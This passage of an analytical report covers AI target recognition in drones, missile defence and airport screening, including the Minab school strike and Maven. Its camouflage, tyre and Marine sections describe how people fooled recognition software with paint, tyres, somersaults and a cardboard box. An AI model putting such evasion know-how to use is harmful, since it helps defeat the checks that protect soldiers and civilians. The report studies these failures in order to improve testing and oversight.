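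The type of camera probably matters more. Branka Marijan, a researcher at the Canadian peace research institute Project Ploughshares, pointed out in Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* that thermal cameras detect heat from engines and bodies. Stripes would offer very little protection against a drone that relied mainly on a thermal camera. The Hornet normally carries two daytime cameras, though Russian sources reported an experimental thermal version in early spring 2026. The defence ministry says its drones tell real equipment from decoys by shape, surface texture and heat. Paint mainly changes the texture, so software that used all three should be harder to fool.

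Distance may also limit the effect. At 500 metres, each pixel of the camera in the example above covers about 21 centimetres of the truck. Stripes narrower than that would blur together, and the truck would look pale grey. It might still differ from the dark green trucks in the training data, but less than it does in close-up photographs.

The paint covers the truck on every side, so this problem would remain even from a familiar viewing angle. An unusual angle could make it worse, because separate difficulties tend to compound, as rotation and distance did in Abbas and Deny's tests.

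Public records of strikes are not enough to determine how well the paint works. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, cites an analysts' count of 130 medium-range strikes on Russian logistics vehicles in May 2026. Most of these strikes came before the first reports of striped trucks. The count also excludes cases where a drone flew past a truck without recognising it, which is what the paint is meant to cause.

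In an interview for *Inside Ukraine’s AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines* (Altman, 2026), an anonymous officer of Ukraine's Azov corps said on 9 June that Russia had no effective way yet to protect its supply trucks. The officer was speaking about all countermeasures, including nets and guards with shotguns. The remark is weak evidence about the stripes in particular, which had been around for less than two weeks and appeared on an unknown number of trucks.

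Ukrainian developers could measure how paint affects target recognition without waiting for a battle. They could film a captured truck from a drone at several heights and distances, then paint it and repeat the same flights. Comparing the detection rates would separate the effect of the paint from that of the viewing angle.

### Tyres on aircraft, and the time it takes to retrain

Russia had tried a similar trick with aircraft. Satellite images from August 2023 show bombers at the Engels-2 air base with car or truck tyres laid across their wings. The War Zone's *Russia Really Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Attack* suggested that the tyres might break up the aircraft's heat pattern and confuse cruise missiles that compare their sensor images with stored ones, but added that nobody knew how well this worked.

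In September 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said at a public discussion in Washington that with tyres on a plane's wings, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* treated the remark as confirmation of Russia's purpose. The remark is informed support for the idea that tyres can confuse recognition software, but Moore gave no error rates and did not describe any missile that had missed because of tyres.

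Russia has also painted outlines of bombers on its airfields, probably to draw missiles away from the real ones. The paintings are meant to make a recognition system detect an aircraft that isn't there, whereas tyres are meant to make it miss a real one. A painting should be most convincing from directly overhead, where a real aircraft also shows mainly its outline. From a lower angle, a camera could show that the painting is flat.

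Moore was mainly concerned with how quickly soldiers can retrain their software. If they need six months to retrain a model to handle tyres on wings, the enemy can put something else on the wings the next day and defeat it again. Humphreys made the same point about the trucks, saying that developers would need thousands of images of the new paint to retrain the classifier, and Russia could then change the pattern.

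If Russia introduced a new camouflage pattern every 30 days, and Ukrainian developers needed 10 days to collect images, retrain the model and update the drones, each pattern would work for only its first 10 days. If the update took more than 30 days and learning one pattern did not help with the next, the software would never recognize the pattern in use. Brave1, a Ukrainian government initiative for military technology, told RFE/RL that Ukraine was continuously adapting to new camouflage but would not give details.

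### Marines who somersaulted past a detector

Unlike a truck, a person can change shape as well as colour. The defence analyst Paul Scharre describes an American test of this in *Four Battlegrounds* (2023). DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was developing a robot to detect people approaching a squad. Marines spent six days walking around in front of it to provide training data. On the seventh day, they tried to touch the robot without being detected.

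Phil Root, a DARPA official, told Scharre that the robot detected none of the eight Marines. Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* reports that two Marines somersaulted for 300 metres, two others hid under a cardboard box, and one held a stripped fir tree in front of him.

Only the somersaults are evidence about pose, because the box and the tree hid the Marines' bodies. A somersaulting Marine is fully visible but curled up and often upside down. Recognizing him is harder than recognizing a rigid object like a bus on its side, because a person can bend at every joint. Root said that a tank looks like a tank even when it is moving, while a person looks different walking than standing.

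Even the somersaults do not show whether an unusual pose alone can defeat the software, because the Marines also moved in an unusual way and the software may have learned to look for the rhythm of walking. The two Marines who somersaulted went together, so theirs was in effect a single trial. The published accounts also do not give the robot's detection rate for people who walked up to it normally that day, so it is hard to know how much of the failure the tricks caused. Scharre told Task & Purpose that the test did not represent what AI could do by 2023.

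The Marine example still shows why training data needs variety. The Marines apparently spent the six days of image collection walking, so more days of the same would have added little. A better training set would include people crawling, crouching, lying down and carrying things. Variety also matters for weapons, because a wounded soldier may lie in a position that was rare in the training data. Even if the software recognised the soldier as a person, it would also need to recognise that the soldier could no longer fight, which is harder.

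### When broader recognition endangers civilians

Developers could prepare for disguises by training a model on trucks in thousands of random paint schemes. Simulated images would make this fairly cheap. This training would force the model to rely less on paint and more on shape, but a civilian truck can have the same shape as a military one.

De Cubber suggested that green paint and the "Z" symbol of Russia's invasion would be obvious cues for the software. A model that relies on them can miss a striped army truck, but ignoring them may lead it to flag a civilian truck of the same make. De Cubber warned RFE/RL that if you train an algorithm on military buses, "you wouldn't want it to generalize the detection to school buses". This is a danger in the current campaign because drones attack trucks on roads that civilians also use.

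Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 military and 900 civilian vehicles use a road in a day. A narrow model flags 60 of the military vehicles and 1% of the civilian ones, or 9, so about 87% of its flags are correct. A broader model flags 90 military vehicles and 10% of the civilian ones, or 90, so only half of its flags are correct. The broader model finds 30 more military vehicles, but the operator has to reject 81 more civilian ones.

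Training the software to look specifically for stripes may not avoid this trade-off. Newdick notes that nothing else on the battlefield looks like these trucks, so a drone could treat the pattern as a sign of the enemy. Marijan warns that a model trained too aggressively on a pattern might flag a logo on a civilian vehicle or something printed on a building. Both could be right, depending on how much the model relies on the stripes. Requiring a truck's shape as well as the stripes before flagging anything would be safer.

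The Azov officer told Altman that intelligence staff tell the drone units which types of vehicle and cargo to attack. Even perfect recognition of the vehicle would not show what a closed truck is carrying, because a camera cannot see inside it.

### What the operator decides

A Brave1 spokesman told RFE/RL that drone strikes are "always authorized by a human". The Azov officer said the unit's drones can recognise and attack a target without an operator, but its policy is to leave the decision to a person. Small Wars Journal also reports that Ukraine's rules prohibit fully autonomous targeting at the final stage.

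These are statements by the Ukrainian side about its own conduct, and they could describe different practices. An operator who picks one truck on a screen has authorised a strike on that truck, while someone who sends a drone to attack any truck on a stretch of road has authorised a strike in a much weaker sense. Brave1's statement does not distinguish between these cases, though the Azov officer's policy and Shumlianskyi's description of the Hornet both suggest that an operator picks the specific target.

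The operator who chooses the target can catch false alarms if the picture is clear enough to tell a military truck from a civilian one. Humphreys says that a person can easily recognize a truck despite the stripes, so an operator watching the video may also catch one that the software has missed. But the system lets one person launch several drones at once. An operator who looks only at the vehicles the software flags can miss a striped truck, just as a checkpoint screener who sees only the images that trigger an alarm can miss a knife. The stripes may therefore become more useful to Russia as each operator handles more drones.

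After a drone locks onto a vehicle, the operator may not be able to correct a mistake. If jamming cuts the link, the drone keeps flying towards the vehicle, even if a clearer picture would have shown that it was civilian.

The Ukrainian news agency UNN asked experts whether software could replace drone operators altogether. In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, one expert warned that an error during a long autonomous flight could endanger friendly forces or civilians, and expected operators to remain for at least the medium term.

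### A drone that chose its own target in Sweden

In January 2026, a drone at a Swedish test range found several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, flew to it and dropped an explosive. The arms manufacturer BAE Systems Bofors ran the drone programme, and the Swedish company Scaleout Systems supplied the software. According to TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, people set the limits of the mission and pressed a button to start it, and a pilot stood by but did not intervene. Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* reports that the drone searched for about 200 seconds and finished the mission in under 320.

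People had therefore authorised a kind of mission, and the software chose the vehicle. Earlier autonomous weapons could also choose targets. Israel's Harpy has been able to find and attack radar transmitters since the 1990s, but it homes in on their signals, whereas the Swedish drone had to recognise objects in images.

Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026) explains how such a system works, although it may describe a different flight. The drone ran a very small YOLO detector onboard and gave each detected object a weighted score. The company does not publish the formula, but it says targets differ in class, number of sightings and detector confidence. If confidence raises the score, a model that assigns high confidence to its errors, like the one in the Air Force test, could rank a harmless vehicle above a real target.

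The system also uses the label to estimate distance. It calculates the distance as $d = fL/s$, where $f$ is the camera's focal length, $L$ is the approximate real size of that type of vehicle, and $s$ is the vehicle's size in the image. A wrong label therefore gives a wrong distance. If the software mistook a truck 2.5 metres wide for a car 1.8 metres wide, and used the width for this calculation, it would place the truck 28% too close. Scaleout says that its distance estimates were off by 0.5% to 5% in single frames, and that averaging them brought the estimated position to within 1 or 2 metres of the target.

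If the drone loses sight of its target, it flies to the last known position and looks again. It resumes the attack when it detects the target with enough confidence. By then, it may be viewing the vehicle from another side, so the software needs to recognise the vehicle from more than one angle.

The January strike shows that a small drone can carry out the whole sequence without a person choosing the target. One success on a prepared range is little evidence of how often the drone would choose correctly on a road with civilian traffic. Scaleout itself writes that camouflage and new types of target will degrade a fixed model. It proposes that each unit retrain the model on what its drones encounter and share the updates with other units, but it gives no figures for how quickly this works against a new disguise. A more informative trial would repeat the flight many times, with civilian trucks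 on the range and the engineering vehicle painted, partly covered and parked at different angles.

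## Human review of targets: the Patriot missile in 2003 and the Maven system in 2026

Having a person approve each strike makes weak recognition software safe only if that person usually notices its mistakes. Armed forces often cite this approval in answer to worries about such software. In two American cases, people received a wrong label and the strike still went ahead. In March 2003 the crew of a Patriot battery, a ground unit that fires missiles at aircraft and other missiles, had about a minute to question the label, and shot down a British jet. In February 2026 American missiles destroyed a school in Minab, Iran, that military records still listed as a Revolutionary Guard facility. The site had gone through a targeting system called Maven and several stages of human review. A reviewer would face much the same problem if software mislabeled an object seen from an unfamiliar angle, though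 neither of these mistakes arose that way.

### The loss of Tornado ZG710

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003 (still 22 March in London), a Patriot missile hit a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. The missile struck at about 18,000 feet, just after the pilot had begun to descend, and killed both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of an RAF board of inquiry.

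The Patriot system's computer classified radar tracks, rather than images, by how an object flew and whether it answered an electronic query called identification friend or foe (IFF), to which friendly aircraft reply automatically. As the Tornado descended, its flight profile fitted the criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmitters such as the battery's own. The crew's display showed the aircraft as one of these missiles, heading straight at them. They queried the track, got no reply and fired, as their self-defence rules allowed.

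This fault was nearly the opposite of brittleness. The criteria covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, so they were broad enough to include a jet coming in to land. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

The crew's IFF query was a poor check on the label, because the computer had assigned the label partly on the basis of a missing IFF reply. A reply would have identified the aircraft as friendly, and the board concluded that it would have prevented both the label and the launch. But the lack of a reply was weak evidence that the aircraft was hostile, since a friendly aircraft with broken equipment would not reply either.

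Several other safeguards also failed:

| Safeguard | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Encrypted IFF (Mode 4) | The battery's equipment worked, but the Tornado's had a fault, most likely a power failure |
| Unencrypted IFF (Mode 1), used by all coalition aircraft | The battery did not have the codes loaded |
| Check before take-off | Ground staff found Mode 4 working, but there is no firm evidence that it answered any query during the flight |
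| Cockpit warning | Some power failures did not trigger it, so the Tornado's crew did not know to follow the procedure for a failed IFF |
| Contact with headquarters | The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through another battery |
| Flight routes | The Tornado kept to the published speed and height, but the procedures did not take account of where the Patriots were |

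Ivor Caplin (2004), then a British defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. The Cove, an Australian Army website, compares the accident to Swiss cheese, an image accident researchers often use for gaps in several layers of protection that happen to line up. The image is slightly misleading because some of the gaps were connected, so the six safeguards protected the aircraft less well than six independent ones would have. The board thought that poor communications might have made it harder for the battery to get the Mode 1 codes. Even if the battery had had the codes, a power failure that disabled the Tornado's Mode 4 might also have disabled Mode 1.

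### What the Patriot crew could have done differently

The crew had about one minute to decide. According to the board, the Patriot system would probably have reclassified the Tornado if they had waited, because its flight path was changing. But they had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

The Register (2004) quoted a description of the American troops as "inexperienced". The board said the crew were fully trained, but that their training had focused on generic threats rather than Iraqi ones or false alarms. More of the same training would probably not have helped, and might have strengthened the habit of firing early.

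Automation bias is people's tendency to rely too much on an automated system. They may act on a wrong output without checking it enough, or overlook a problem because the system gave no warning. The Patriot crew's mistake resembles the first form, although "bias" makes it sound like a personal failing when the Army had taught them to trust the system.

The crew needed to know how often the label was false, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that 1,000 friendly flights pass near a battery during a campaign, that one in 100 has a silent IFF, and that one in ten of those flies like an anti-radiation missile. The system will then mislabel one friendly aircraft as a missile, on average. If there is a one in ten chance that the enemy fires a real missile at the battery, about ten in every eleven missile labels will be false. A crew told this in advance would have a good reason to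 use more of their minute, though waiting would still be dangerous if the missile were real.

On 2 April, less than two weeks after the loss of the Tornado, Patriots also shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that was returning to its aircraft carrier, killing the pilot, Lt. Nathan White.

### What Maven does, and how accurate it was in 2024

The Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, does much more than classify images. A Bloomberg investigation, published in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), describes software that combines more than 150 data inputs and helps staff plan and coordinate operations, from choosing targets to commanding forces. Maven sits between the original intelligence and the later stages of review, which have traditionally involved imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders, among others.

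According to chorrocks in *Virtual Intelligence and the Kill Chain*, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that Maven had combined eight or nine separate targeting systems. A single platform saves staff from copying information between systems. But a wrong entry can also reach every later reviewer in the same form, and reviewers who all see that entry may mistake it for agreement between sources.

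In 2024, Bloomberg published accuracy figures for Maven's image recognition. Soldiers of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for the software. In snow, the software's accuracy fell to 30% or less. Snow hides parts of a vehicle and changes the ground around it, so the software failed under changed conditions, though not necessarily because of the viewing angle.

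These figures are out of date, because developers have had more than two years to improve the software. They also omit how often the soldiers or the software mistook something else for a tank.

They do show how much depends on how soldiers and software work together. If soldiers and software both search every image and make errors independently, together they miss only about 6% of tanks (0.16 × 0.40). If the soldiers see only the objects that the software flags, and confirm 84% of the real tanks among them, they find 50% of all tanks. In snow, where the software finds 30% of tanks, they find 25%.

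### What is established about the Minab strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times. Other counts are higher, including the 175 deaths reported in Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare*.

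There is strong evidence that the missiles were American. According to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, which Iran does not possess. Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation told Bloomberg that some staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible.

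The building stood on land that had once been part of a military compound. Commercial satellite images show that walls and separate entrances divided it from the base by 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch and play markings. These images contained enough information to question the target years before the strike.

### What officials say went wrong, and what Palantir disputes

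Most of what is publicly known about the causes comes from officials who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg. They described a series of missed opportunities. In 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. The old classification stayed in place. Staff entered the site into Maven with other potential targets, and it became one of the recommended targets for the first day.

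The Trump administration wanted an overwhelming opening attack, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. In earlier conflicts, staff had spent hours preparing lists of proposed targets, but Maven reduced much of that work to several minutes.

The officials also said that some staff at US Central Command, which carried out the strike, relied too much on the AI in Maven. These staff expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why. If this account is right, they showed the second form of automation bias, because they took the lack of a warning as a sign that somebody or something had checked the record.

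According to the Los Angeles Times, Palantir denies responsibility for the data in Maven or for spotting faults in the intelligence, and says that nothing shows its software caused the error. Two people familiar with its contracts told Bloomberg that the government has primary responsibility for the quality of the data, but that users often come to expect such tools to do things that are not in the contracts. Palantir's statement and the officials' account could both be correct, since the software may have worked as specified while its users relied on it for a check that it did not perform.

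The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* points out that the public evidence does not show that an AI system decided to attack the school. Adm. Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, has said people kept final authority over what to attack and when. But human approval explains little unless we know what the person saw and had time to check.

### What the Pentagon has released

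The Pentagon began its full investigation in March 2026. Officials told Bloomberg in September that the report had been almost complete for several months, but the Pentagon has not published it. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that the Pentagon had "no updates to announce" and that, according to sources, advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth planned to withhold the report until after the elections. In November, a Pentagon official again declined to discuss the strike, citing an ongoing investigation.

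Members of Congress have tried to force the Pentagon to release its report. Senators sought to withhold Hegseth's travel funds until it did so (ABC News, *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report*, June 2026). A House defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completion, but would not by itself make it public.

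In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission on Iran found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime and that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target, according to the Los Angeles Times and Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. A White House spokeswoman dismissed the findings, saying that the UN Human Rights Council had "accomplished nothing for human rights".

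Until the Pentagon's report is public, nobody outside the government can compare the officials' account with records of who opened the target's file, how long they had it open and what the file contained. It would also be useful to know whether Maven ranked the site highly because of an AI model's output or because people had already given it a high priority.

### Could software have caught the mistake?

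The best argument for software in targeting is that people make deadly identification errors without it and rarely have time for checks it could do. In August 2021, before the Pentagon made Maven central to its operations, an American drone strike in Kabul killed 10 civilians after a misidentification. A fair test would compare reviewers who have good software with reviewers who have none, not with perfect reviewers.

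Checking old records is a promising use of language models. Benvanroo advocates this in the blog post *V-2 Rockets, Teslas, and Iran*, which imagines a model checking the Minab entry against newer sources. In this thought experiment, the model finds a playground in a 2025 satellite image, a news article about the school's opening and a report with enrolment figures, all of which contradict a military record last updated in 2014. Palantir has since built something similar. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that Maven can now recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, and that it has already caught some anomalies.

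Such a check could help even if it made many errors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of 1,000 proposed targets have dangerously outdated records. Software detects 16 of them and wrongly flags 5% of the other 980, or 49, leaving staff with 65 entries to examine. At an hour each, 13 people could examine these in five hours, while all 1,000 would take them nearly ten eight-hour days. But the software would miss four outdated entries, and staff who assumed it had found them all would repeat the mistake that officials described at Central Command.

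The defence analyst John Arquilla, in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, is sceptical of AI-aided bombing campaigns but thinks AI can help smaller forces on the battlefield. He cites a 2019 wargame at Fort Benning in which AI managed surveillance for a small force and people managed it for a much larger attacker. The small force won easily. The result suggests that faster analysis can be a military advantage, but a single wargame is weak evidence, and the result does not show how many targets the AI identified correctly.

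### What current models did with images of the school

Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026) offers some evidence on whether general-purpose AI models would recognize the building as a school. Vals AI, an evaluation company in San Francisco, gave models from several developers real satellite images of the area and asked them to mark military targets. The images dated from 2024 and 2025, years after the wall went up. The models answered with boxes or coordinates, and the researchers counted an error when a box covered the school or a point fell inside its outline, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target*.

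Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school in 22 of 32 ordinary trials (69%), more often than any other model. OpenAI's models never marked it, as NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests* reports. The models were all given the same kind of overhead image, so the difference came from how they interpreted a building next to a base, not from the viewing angle.

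The test does not show that AI chose the real target, or that Claude or any other model tested played a part in the February strike. Vals AI did not measure general targeting accuracy or reproduce real American military procedures, and the researchers had no access to government versions of the models. An Anthropic spokesperson told Bloomberg that the test assessed Claude's image recognition, not its competence or involvement in any real operation, and said that today's most advanced AI systems are not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons.

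Thirty-two trials at one site also leave a lot of uncertainty. If the trials are independent, 22 errors in 32 are consistent with a true error rate of about 51% to 82%, and no errors in 32 with a rate of up to about 9%. Neither figure can be applied to schools elsewhere.

The result is still a warning about using such a model as a second check on a target list. New images did not prevent the mistake, so up-to-date data alone may not be enough. The instructions may matter too. Vals AI asked the models to find military targets, while benvanroo's hypothetical check looks for evidence that a listed target is wrong. That check also uses news and school records as well as images. A useful follow-up would give the same models both tasks at many sites, including schools beside bases and real military buildings.

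### What a reviewer needs

Some critics think the debate about human control distracts from the quality of the software. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, argues that a narrow focus on oversight and on companies' "red lines" hides how inaccurate generative AI is. *Testing the Limits* (Shoker and Dorsey, 2026) similarly argues that these red lines set a low bar by concentrating on extreme cases such as fully autonomous weapons. The Minab strike partly supports these critics, because people approved it and a rule requiring their approval would not have stopped it. But a more accurate image classifier would not have stopped it either if everyone had still relied on the old record.

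A reviewer needs enough time to look for a reason not to strike. Arquilla calculates that about 500 strikes a day in the opening weeks left just under three minutes per target. That figure is the 1,440 minutes in a day divided by 500, so it measures the average interval between strikes, not the time anyone spent reviewing them. Fifty teams working in parallel around the clock would each have had well over two hours per target. Staff had also chosen the first day's targets before the war began. The officials' statement that the deadline compressed the final work is better evidence of haste.

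The reasons for haste were very different in the two cases. If the object approaching the Patriot battery had been a missile, waiting could have killed the crew. The Minab building was not going to move, so planners could have put it on a later list while somebody looked at a recent image. Delay is a military disadvantage when commanders want to hit everything before the enemy can respond, but the disadvantage of holding back one doubtful building out of more than 1,000 targets would probably have been small.

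The reviewer also needs a source that does not share the original error. The Patriot crew had only a radar label and the missing reply that had helped produce that label. At Minab, a recent satellite image or a call to someone who knew the town would have been more useful than another person reading the same database entry. A high confidence score cannot replace an independent source, since the model in the Air Force test gave high scores even when it was wrong.

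The value of a second source can be calculated. Suppose that 95% of the sites on a target list really are military, so the odds are 19 to 1 that any one of them is. Suppose also that a second check marks 90% of the real military sites as military. If it marks 69% of the civilian sites too, as Claude Opus 5.5 did with the school, its agreement raises the odds only slightly:

$$19 \times \frac{0.90}{0.69} \approx 25$$

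Of every 1,000 sites that passed this check, about 39 would be civilian. If the check wrongly marked only 5% of civilian sites, the odds that a site was military would rise to 342 to 1, and about three in 1,000 would be civilian. A weak second check therefore adds little safety, but it can make a reviewer much more certain.

People whose whole job is to look for civilians can provide some of this independence. According to Bloomberg's sources, Hegseth's cuts reduced the Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm by about 90%, and Central Command's team from 10 people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the Minab site, partly because of the cuts and partly because planners chose not to involve them. Their review had become routine but was not mandatory. The officials did not know whether it would have raised doubts about the site.

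Finally, a reviewer needs the authority to stop a strike and a way to make that decision take effect. The Patriot crew could have held their fire, but their training encouraged them to shoot. The analyst who noticed the changes at Minab in 2019 apparently had no effective way to correct the target record. A similar gap allowed police to confront students at Kenwood High School after staff had cancelled the alert. If a recorded doubt automatically suspended a target until someone resolved it, a note like the analyst's could have kept the school at Minab off the target list. A strike on a fixed building should also wait if the reviewer runs out of time. A battery under missile attack cannot always wait, so its crew depend more on narrow criteria, working communications and practice with false alarms.

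## Independent checks, testing and rules that could reduce the risk

A second check by another program, another sensor or a person is useful to the extent that it catches what the first one misses. Airports and armed forces can also set software not to classify unfamiliar images, test it on images taken from many angles and limit where a weapon may attack. Each measure takes time, adds expense or causes some targets to be missed. American policy already requires some of these measures for weapons, but states meeting in Geneva have not agreed whether any international rules should be binding.

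### When a second check helps

Suppose that two detectors each miss 10% of threats, and that an alarm from either leads to a search. The share of threats that get past both is

$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(\text{first misses}) \times P(\text{second misses, given that the first has missed})$$

If the errors are independent, the last term is 10% and both detectors miss 1% of threats. In the Auburn experiment, however, YOLOv3 failed on 75.5% of the poses that Inception-v3 had misclassified. If the second detector shared the first one's weaknesses to that degree, both would miss 7.55% of threats, and the second would catch only about a quarter of the threats the first one missed. The 75.5% figure comes from computer-drawn everyday objects and is used here only to illustrate the arithmetic, not to estimate the performance of baggage or military software.

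Engineers call errors that tend to fall on the same cases correlated errors. On a scale where 0 means independent and 1 means identical, the correlation in this example is

$$\rho = \frac{0.0755 - 0.10^2}{0.10 \times 0.90} \approx 0.73$$

The table compares possible second checks for a detector that misses 10% of threats.

| Second check | Share of threats it misses alone | Share both miss |
|---|---|---|
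| None | – | 10% |
| Similar model with correlated errors | 10% | 7.55% |
| Weaker check with independent errors | 30% | 3% |
| Equally good check with independent errors | 10% | 1% |

Although the weaker check misses three times as many threats as the similar model when used alone, adding it leaves fewer than half as many undetected as adding the similar model does. A different sensor or viewpoint can therefore reduce missed threats more than a second model trained on similar images. A thermal camera is largely unaffected by paint, a second drone can see the other side of a truck, and a second X-ray view or a CT scan can show a knife that was edge-on in the first image.

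Different equipment does not guarantee independent errors. A thick metal plate can block both views of a two-view X-ray scanner, and a single power failure may have disabled two of the Tornado's identification signals. Another sensor also adds weight and uses power, which matters on a small drone.

For weapons, the safer rule is usually to attack only if both checks agree. Suppose each check finds 90% of military trucks and mistakes 2% of civilian trucks for military ones. If their errors are independent, both mistake the same civilian truck 0.04% of the time, or once in 2,500 trucks. If the second check repeats 75.5% of the first one's mistakes, the rate is 1.51%, or about once in 66. However, the independent checks would agree on only 81% of the military trucks, compared with almost 88% for the correlated pair. The correlated pair misses fewer targets partly because the second check seldom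 disagrees with the first.

To find out how well two products work together, a buyer has to run both on the same test cases and count how often both fail on the same case, because their separate error rates do not show this.

### Declining to answer

Software can also pass a doubtful image to a person. If a wrong answer costs $C$, a person's review costs $R$, and the probability that the software is right is $p$, it should decline when the expected cost of an error exceeds the cost of the review:

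$$(1-p)\,C > R, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p < 1 - \frac{R}{C}$$

If an error is 20 times as bad as sending the case for review, for example, the software should answer only when it is at least 95% likely to be right.

This rule works only if the classifier's confidence matches its accuracy, which is often not the case on unfamiliar images, as in the Air Force test. Developers can instead add a separate check that compares each new image with the training data and withholds a classification if the image differs too much.

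Recent results suggest that such checks work well when the change is simple. In the 2025 FoCAL study, a quick check distinguished upright from rotated photographs with 95% accuracy. Even a check this accurate would produce many needless reviews if rotated images were rare. If one image in 100 were rotated and the check were wrong 5% of the time on both kinds, it would send 95 rotated images and 495 upright ones for review out of every 10,000, so only 16% of the images reviewed would be rotated.

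In Shaya's 2026 radar experiments, networks usually mislabelled a vehicle shown from a new angle, even though their training images included that vehicle from other angles and other vehicles from that angle. A check that looks for generally strange images could easily let such images through, although Shaya measured the labels, not a check of this kind. Neither study shows how often such a check would flag a knife on its edge in a full suitcase.

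Even a mediocre familiarity check might be worth having at a checkpoint. In the earlier example of alarm-only viewing, the software flagged half of the items in awkward positions and the screener recognised 80% of those, so 60% of the awkwardly positioned items got through. If a familiarity check sent the screener half of the ones the software had missed, 40% would get through. If it also sent 5,000 harmless bags out of 100,000 for review, viewing those images at 10 seconds each would take about 14 hours, compared with 278 hours for viewing every image.

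Declining is harder for weapons. A drone that has lost its radio link cannot refer the decision to a person, so it can only break off the attack, and a missile-defence crew may have no time for a review. An enemy could also exploit the check. If drones declined to attack any truck that looked strange, Russia could protect its trucks by painting them all strangely. That risk may still be acceptable on a road with civilian traffic.

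### Testing across angles and conditions

A tester can vary an object's angle, distance and surroundings and report a score for each combination. This would reveal weaknesses that are hard to see in an average score, such as the poor results at a 60° depression angle in Shaya's radar tests.

The cost grows quickly with the number of combinations. For one type of vehicle, headings in steps of 10 degrees and six depression angles give 216 views. Three distances and four conditions, such as bare, painted, netted and snow-covered, raise that to 2,592 combinations. To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate in one combination is below $p$, a tester needs $n$ independent trials without a miss, where

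$$(1-p)^n \leq 0.05$$

For a miss rate below 5%, $n$ is 59, and for one below 1% it is 299. Testing all 2,592 combinations to the 5% standard would take about 153,000 images of a single type of vehicle. A drone can film that many frames in a few hours, but consecutive frames are nearly identical, so they do not count as independent trials. Even good software, with a true miss rate of 2% for every combination, would miss at least once in 59 trials for about 70% of the combinations, and the tester would have to collect more images for each of those.

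It costs less to search for weak spots with simulated images and confirm them with real ones. Developers of CT software can rotate a complete 3D scan digitally, which makes it practical to test a fine grid of viewing angles. Simulation is still a rough guide for radar, since networks trained only on simulated images recognised about 87% of real ones.

A grid can also miss failures between its points. In the Auburn experiment, the closest failure found was typically about 8 degrees from a pose the classifier had recognised, so a 30-degree grid could miss it. Testers can add random angles and search more finely around any failure. They should then publish the results for the worst groups of views as well as the average, or at least give them to the buyer.

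### Covert tests and retesting

A grid test measures only the software. In a covert test, somebody tries to get a test item through a working checkpoint without warning the staff, so the result also depends on the screeners and procedures. A covert test could have exposed the conveyor fault at Cologne/Bonn, where staff recognised suspicious items but the machine returned the bag.

However, covert tests produce few results. At one test a week, an airport would need more than a year to record the 59 successes that show a miss rate below 5%, and the supplier might update the software in the meantime. Threat image projection is much cheaper because it needs no real item. But under alarm-only viewing, it tests the software only if the fictional weapon is added to the image before the software analyses it. If the weapon is added afterwards, the test measures only the screener.

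The Marines who evaded DARPA's robot show the value of letting testers choose their own tactics. When they spent a day trying to fool it, they exposed a weakness that had not shown up in six days of routine walking. Armies could similarly put civilian trucks and disguised vehicles on a test range without telling the operators which were which.

Retesting after an update can be quick if testers keep a fixed set of images and compare the old and new versions on each one. Suppose an update corrects 40 errors on 1,000 images and makes 20 new ones. Average accuracy rises by 2 percentage points, but if all 20 new errors involve knives seen edge-on, smugglers have a new way to get knives through screening. Developers should keep part of the set secret from the people who train the software, or the software may improve only on the test images.

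A new sensor costs more to test because the old images no longer represent those the software will process. European test results for airport software already apply only to the listed scanner and software version.

### Limits on place, time and target

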